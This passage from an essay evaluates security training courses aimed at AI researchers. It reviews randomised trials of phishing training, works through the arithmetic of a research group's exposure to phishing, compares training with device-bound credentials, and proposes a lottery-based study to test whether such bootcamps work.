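The organisers could reply that they train specialists and don't run staff inductions. A lab needs to teach all new employees about passwords, updates and suspicious emails, but it can do that in an hour. Teaching those basics wouldn't justify bringing twenty people to London for a month. Few people can judge whether a sealed chip or an isolated network would stop a capable attacker, and participants need weeks of practice to learn how.

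This answer works well for phishing drills and most other daily habits. It also fits the Singapore course, whose participants had presumably sat through many inductions and perhaps designed some. Warwick and XLab don't offer to train people to defend an organisation, so leaving out an organisation's staff isn't a failing on their part.

That answer is weaker for insider threats, because deciding who may open which files, what to monitor and how a frightened employee can report a threat is specialist work too. RAND's security levels include much of it. A specialist who knows only the technical half may protect a system well against outsiders but leave two hundred people inside the organisation with unrestricted access.

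It also doesn't fully cover researchers who go back to small groups. The AI Security Forum hopes that some participants will use what they learn in their current work, and the London bootcamp was open to students. If only one person in a group of twelve has taken a security course, she will probably end up running the induction, keeping the list of accounts and writing the departure checklist, whether or not the course prepared her for these tasks.

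Specialists also need to understand daily habits because people work around controls that get in their way. According to Cakar's account, Barak told his Harvard class that this makes very cumbersome security useless. His example was PGP, an email encryption program that few people used for decades because it was too much trouble, whereas messaging apps now encrypt by default. A course could teach this by asking participants to spend an afternoon doing ordinary research with the control they built that morning in place.

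The missing material could fit in half a day, which is 5% of the AI Security Forum's ten-day syllabus and about 3% of London's three taught weeks. Participants could return to the tree they drew on the first day, add a branch for a colleague who is dishonest, frightened or about to leave, and work out which of their new controls would still help.

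## Does security training work?

Half a day on insider threats would be worth adding only if it changed what participants did afterwards. Researchers have tested whether training changes behaviour on a large scale for only one kind of security training, which teaches ordinary staff to recognise phishing emails. The results are discouraging, but they concern only safer habits, one of the three aims of training. Much less is known about the other two, building technical skill and producing recruits for security jobs.

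### Safer habits

Many large employers send staff fake phishing emails and show anyone who clicks the link a page that explains the mistake and gives advice. This is called embedded training. To find out whether the page helps, an employer has to withhold it from a random group of staff. Without that comparison, a fall in clicks might only mean that the later emails were easier to spot.

UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, ran a trial of phishing training in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 19,789 employees, who received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. When employees clicked the link, four groups saw different versions of a training page and a fifth saw only an error message.

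The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The wording of the email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% fell for one about holiday policy. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth.

Few employees read the training. More than half of the visits to the page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. The lesson may have helped them, or careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues cautiously favour the first explanation, because people who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't. But finishing an interactive lesson required answering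 every question, which probably selects for careful people more strongly than scrolling to the bottom of a page.

The hospital's staff also had to take a security course every year. Employees who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had last done so more than a year earlier. This is weaker evidence than the trial, since nobody was chosen at random to skip the course, and a benefit that never faded would produce the same pattern. But a lasting benefit seems unlikely, because in earlier studies people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within about five months.

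The trial covered one organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. The error message may also have made some untrained employees suspicious, which would hide part of the training's benefit.

An earlier trial at a large company had a worse result. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees for 15 months, during which each received eight fake phishing emails. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, about 27% more often. The page may have given them a false sense that the IT department was protecting them. Employees didn't have to read the page, so the trial is evidence only against this way of delivering training.

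*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment at a company, which compared the lesson with a simple warning about the consequences of failing again. The researchers sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks and found that the warning worked at least as well as the lesson. They conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder, not the lesson's content. Rewards for reporting phishing didn't help, and compulsory lessons didn't significantly help the most easily fooled employees. If they are right, OpenAI's frequent reminders to its staff may help as much as its stories about spies.

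In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested compulsory training given before any fake email arrived. Among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, neither lectures nor lectures with interactive exercises made a significant difference to clicks or reports. The trial cannot support so broad a title, because the untrained group had only 462 people and each received a single email. With a click rate of around 10%, chance could move that group's result by almost three percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in San Diego.

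The best evidence for compulsory training comes from 20 European companies with about 1,300 employees, where anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short lesson before returning to normal work. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the failure rate fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But every employee was in the programme, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The emails also varied widely, with the most successful fooling 36% of its recipients and two fooling nobody.

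Tóth and colleagues also stress that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again. Training may not be the reason, since most people who fall for one email in a year would probably avoid the rest without it. In the 15-month trial, 69% of the people who clicked did so only once, even though half of the employees received no training.

The study found that during hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures. Newcomers may not yet know what a normal message from their employer looks like. This matters for university research groups, because a group that replaces a third of its members every year always has newcomers.

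*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest body of data from a university, which covers 17 rounds of fake emails to 19,341 faculty and staff but is not from a randomised trial. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time. Everyone who clicked saw some version of the page, so the data can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click. The estimated increase almost disappeared when the page discussed the emotions the email had played on and urged people to report such messages.

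A wider review, *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), combined 69 studies of many kinds of security training and found similar results. Training raised knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by 1.02 standard deviations, which is a large effect. A standard deviation is a measure of how much people normally differ from one another. The estimated effect on behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so training may improve behaviour a good deal or not at all.

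That review doesn't include the trials in San Diego or at the financial company, because its last search for studies was in August 2023. Some of the behaviour studies it does include relied on what people said about themselves, according to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*. Together, the randomised trials are good evidence that the usual phishing training has a small effect at best, but they leave open whether other training could do better.

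### Small gains in a group of thirty

An attacker trying to get into a research group usually needs to fool only one member. Suppose a convincing email reaches all 30 people in a group and each has an independent 10% chance of falling for it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the attacker has about a 96% chance of fooling at least one person. If training cuts each person's chance to 8%, a slightly larger drop than the one in San Diego, the attacker still has about a 92% chance.

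| Chance that each person is fooled | At least one of 12 | At least one of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 72% | 96% |
| 8% | 63% | 92% |
| 5% | 46% | 79% |
| 2% | 22% | 45% |
| 0.35% | 4% | 10% |

Training would have to cut each member's chance of being fooled to about 1 in 285 to hold the attacker's chance against the larger group to 10%, and no trial has come close. *A Systematic Review of Residual Risk in Cybersecurity Awareness Training*, which covers 26 studies, reports that susceptibility to phishing often stayed above 10% after training.

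A small gain still has some value. If 8% of a 30-person group fall for the email instead of 10%, that is an average of 2.4 people instead of three, so the group has fewer accounts to recover. This matters most when each account gives access to something different, and much less when any one of them gives access to the shared folder with the key.

The same arithmetic can help defenders, because one person who reports a fake email can warn everyone else. The university staff in Hydari and colleagues' data reported 5.6% of the fake emails. At that rate, the chance that at least one person in a group of 30 reports a given email is about 82%. In the 15-month trial, employees reported suspicious emails with a button in their email program. Lain and colleagues found that a large company could detect a new phishing campaign within minutes this way.

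A report of a phishing email is most useful if it arrives before anyone clicks. Rozema and Davis grouped the employees in their study by training and by the email they received, and in 36% to 55% of these groups, someone reported the email before the first click. Training didn't significantly improve this rate. For a small research group, the hard part may be making sure somebody reads the reports and acts on them, including at weekends.

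### Controls that work after a mistake

A device-bound credential protects an account even when a fake site fools its owner, because the site can't use the login secret. If each person in a group of 30 has a 10% chance of falling for a phishing email, and a stolen password always works, the chance that the group loses at least one account is 96%. If device-bound credentials mean that a stolen password works only 5% of the time, each person's chance of losing an account falls to 0.5%, and the chance that the group loses at least one falls to about 14%.

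The 14% figure is right only if the weak points are independent, which they may not be. If the remaining danger is one forgotten service that accepts everyone's password, either everyone in the group is exposed or no one is, and the figure is closer to 5%. Either way, the improvement is much larger than the improvement from training, and it doesn't depend on how alert people are.

The 5% is an assumption, and the argument for these credentials rests more on how they work than on field trials. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began to require physical keys. This claim is self-reported and has no comparison group, but such a record would be remarkable for a workforce of that size without some strong protection. Ho and colleagues recommend physical keys, or password managers that fill in a password only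 on the correct site, as probably a better use of money than training. They didn't test either, and they warn that both have practical problems.

The 15-month randomised trial also tested warnings, which the company placed at the top of the fake emails that some employees received. Employees who saw a short warning clicked 64% less often than those who saw none. A more detailed warning, which gave reasons for suspicion, cut clicks by 67%, not significantly more. Warnings would probably work less well in daily use, because the company knew which emails were fake, while a real filter has to detect them and will miss some of the best forgeries.

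People still need to be taught how to use a security key, where to keep the spare, and why they should refuse if a caller claiming to be from IT asks them to turn off the protection. A group can teach this in a few minutes when it hands out the keys. The trials give it little reason to spend hours teaching everyone to study suspicious emails.

### Technical skill

The evidence on technical courses is mostly indirect. Prümmer and colleagues combined studies of security training and found a large effect on knowledge and attitudes, so people do seem to learn from it. But those studies were about ordinary computer users, and learning to spot a suspicious link is very different from learning to design a network that an intruder can't cross.

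Bootcamps rely on the idea that people learn security better by doing it than by hearing about it. The available research offers only modest support for this idea, though it is plausible. Prümmer and colleagues found larger effects for games and presentations than for discussions, but the differences were not statistically significant. Results also did not differ significantly between online and in-person training, or between individual and group training. At the financial company, employees who did interactive exercises after their lecture were no better at avoiding fake emails than those who had only the lecture.

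Those exercises asked employees to look for warning signs in sample emails. Participants in the AI Security Forum's ten-day course would instead spend seventy hours building controls, so the results of the email exercises can't show whether the course works.

Skills also fade. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, the gains from a single session of awareness training disappeared after a month. The gains from seventy hours of practice should last longer, particularly for a graduate who uses the skills at work. But a researcher who returns to studying the inner workings of models and doesn't configure a server for six months might forget much of what they learned.

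Attack-and-defence competitions, in which teams break into practice systems or protect them for points, test skill more directly than a quiz does. But the organisers have normally planted a flaw that can be found within a few hours, and the players know it is there. A research group gets no such notice that its calendar tool has a flaw, and its security also depends on work that earns no points in a competition, such as persuading a professor to give up an old account. A high score is therefore good evidence that someone can attack that type of system, but much weaker evidence that they will make their own workplace safer. The score may also reflect skills they already had before the competition.

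A better measure would be a task that resembles the job. An examiner could describe a research group with a dozen accounts, a rented cluster and one borrowed key, and ask the participant to find the weak points and decide what to fix first with $1,000 and two days. Marking the answers would take longer than marking a quiz. The examiner could test retention by setting a different case six months later. Someone would have to visit the participant's own group and see what had changed to measure transfer.

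### Recruits for security jobs

A course that aims to produce recruits should be the easiest of the three to assess, because jobs are easy to count. The useful figures are how many people applied, started and finished, and what they were doing a year or two later. Announcements of the AI security courses can't include most of these figures, because organisers write them before anyone has attended. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, for example, states that the London course aims to give AI safety researchers and engineers "critical security skills". It is unclear whether any of the courses has published a full account of what its graduates did next.

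Even a full account of participants' later jobs would be hard to interpret without a comparison group. Suppose eight participants in the London course had security jobs a year later. Its $223,134 grant would come to about $28,000 per recruit, which is cheap compared with salaries in the field. But the organisers chose people who could program, had passed a test and wanted to work on security, so some might have found such jobs anyway. If six of the eight would have, the course produced only two additional recruits, at about $112,000 each.

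Lists of successful alumni from other AI safety programmes have the same weakness. MIT AI Alignment's list of former members is evidence that the group attracts able people, but it doesn't show how much the group helped them. Students who could get into MIT and chose to spend their evenings on AI safety had a good chance of reaching a frontier lab without the group.

The measure of success also depends on participants' backgrounds. The Singapore course sought people who already worked in security, so its organisers could not count a graduate as a success just for having a security job. They would have to count those who moved into AI security or started working on AI systems in their existing jobs. The London course sought machine-learning researchers, so its successes would include anyone who moved into a security job, as well as researchers who stayed in their old jobs and improved their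 group's defences.

A new recruit adds less if an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled the post. If suitable people are still as scarce as Zabel and Muehlhauser thought in 2019, most recruits are a net gain. Employers could test this by recording how many suitable candidates they turn away.

### People who build better controls

Defenders of the bootcamps make a good argument that the phishing trials measure the wrong thing. They want graduates to design logins, networks and access rules that protect everybody else, including colleagues who fall for phishing emails. On this view, the trials even strengthen the case for bootcamps, because somebody has to build controls that work when training fails.

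A security course could be worth its cost even if most of its graduates never use what they learned, because a few of them could have large effects. Persuading a group of thirty to adopt device-bound credentials does more for its security than making each member slightly less likely to click a phishing link, and one graduate could do that. A graduate who becomes a security specialist at a frontier lab could protect thousands of people.

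However, it replaces one untested claim with another. Nobody has shown that graduates build better controls than they would have built without the course. The phishing research gives reason to doubt it, because training has changed people's knowledge far more reliably than their behaviour. Julia Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that the field had become "extremely good at changing these precursors to behaviour, but not the actual behaviour". Graduates may likewise be able to explain sealed chips but still leave their group's old accounts open.

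Small groups also have a cheaper alternative to training. One place on the London course cost about as much as physical security keys for fifteen groups of twelve people. Along with the keys, a checklist and an afternoon's help might achieve most of what a graduate of the course would. This is a weaker objection to courses that prepare people to work at frontier labs, because no lab can buy off-the-shelf protection against the most capable states. Labs need people who can design that protection.

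### A study that would test this

Organisers could find out fairly cheaply whether a bootcamp works, as long as they had more good applicants than places. The people who nearly got in are an obvious comparison group, because they wanted the same training and had similar abilities. A course with 24 places might proceed like this:

1. The organisers score every application and admit the four strongest applicants outright. Those four stay out of the study.
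2. They take the next 40 applicants, all close to the cut-off, and draw lots for the remaining 20 places. The 20 who miss out form the comparison group.
3. Before the draw, they publish the outcomes they will measure, when they will measure them and how they will analyse the results.
4. Both groups take a practical test before the course, just after it and six months later. The examiners don't know who attended.
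5. A year after the course, an outside assessor, who also doesn't know who attended, checks the security of each person's research group or team.
6. After one year and again after two, the organisers record everyone's job and confirm it with the employer.

The lottery removes selection bias, since only chance separates the two groups. Organisers who want to choose the best people may dislike it, but they would draw lots only among applicants they could barely rank. If they still refused, they could compare the people just above the cut-off with those just below it, though any difference might then arise partly because the organisers had picked the stronger applicants.

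Each aim needs one main outcome. For skill, this could be the score on the practical test after six months, and for recruitment, whether the person holds a job mostly about the security of AI systems. For the claim about better controls, the assessor could check how many of a group's important accounts use device-bound credentials, how many former members still have access, and whether the group can cancel a lost key within an hour, then combine the answers into a single score. Two applicants from the same research group should share one ticket in the lottery, because whatever one fixes will also protect the other.

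The organisers should count people who drop out as part of the group the lottery assigned them to. Otherwise, a course would look more effective if it drove away its weakest participants. They should also record what people in the comparison group do instead. If half of them take another security course, the study measures how much this bootcamp adds beyond the alternatives, which is what a funder needs to know.

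With 20 people in each group, a study can detect only large effects. If the course improved test scores by about 0.9 standard deviations, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. That is a little less than the average effect on knowledge in Prümmer and colleagues' review, so one edition of the course might be enough to detect an effect on test scores. An effect on jobs would be harder to detect. If 20% of the comparison group and 50% of the graduates found relevant posts, the study would need nearly 40 people in each group to have the same chance, so the organisers would have to combine two editions. If the true figures were 20% and 30%, it would need almost 300 in each group, which these courses would take years to supply.

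The tests would cost little compared with the teaching. Paying all 40 people $500 each for their time would come to $20,000, about 9% of the London grant. The assessor's notes would list weaknesses that a thief could use, so each group should receive its own results and the organisers should publish only the totals.

Publishing the choice of outcomes in advance matters because a small study with many measurements will nearly always show an improvement on at least one of them. Phishing research gives reason for caution. A summary on the website of CERIAS (2026), Purdue University's security research centre, describes what seems to be an early stage of Rozema and Davis's trial. According to the summary, employees who did the interactive exercises reported phishing 37% more often than untrained ones, a statistically significant gain, but in the full paper the effect of training on reporting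 was not significant.

A mixed result might be the most useful. If graduates did much better on the practical test but their research groups were no safer a year later, more teaching hours would probably not help. The organisers could instead send an instructor to each graduate's group for two days to help close the old accounts and set up the keys.
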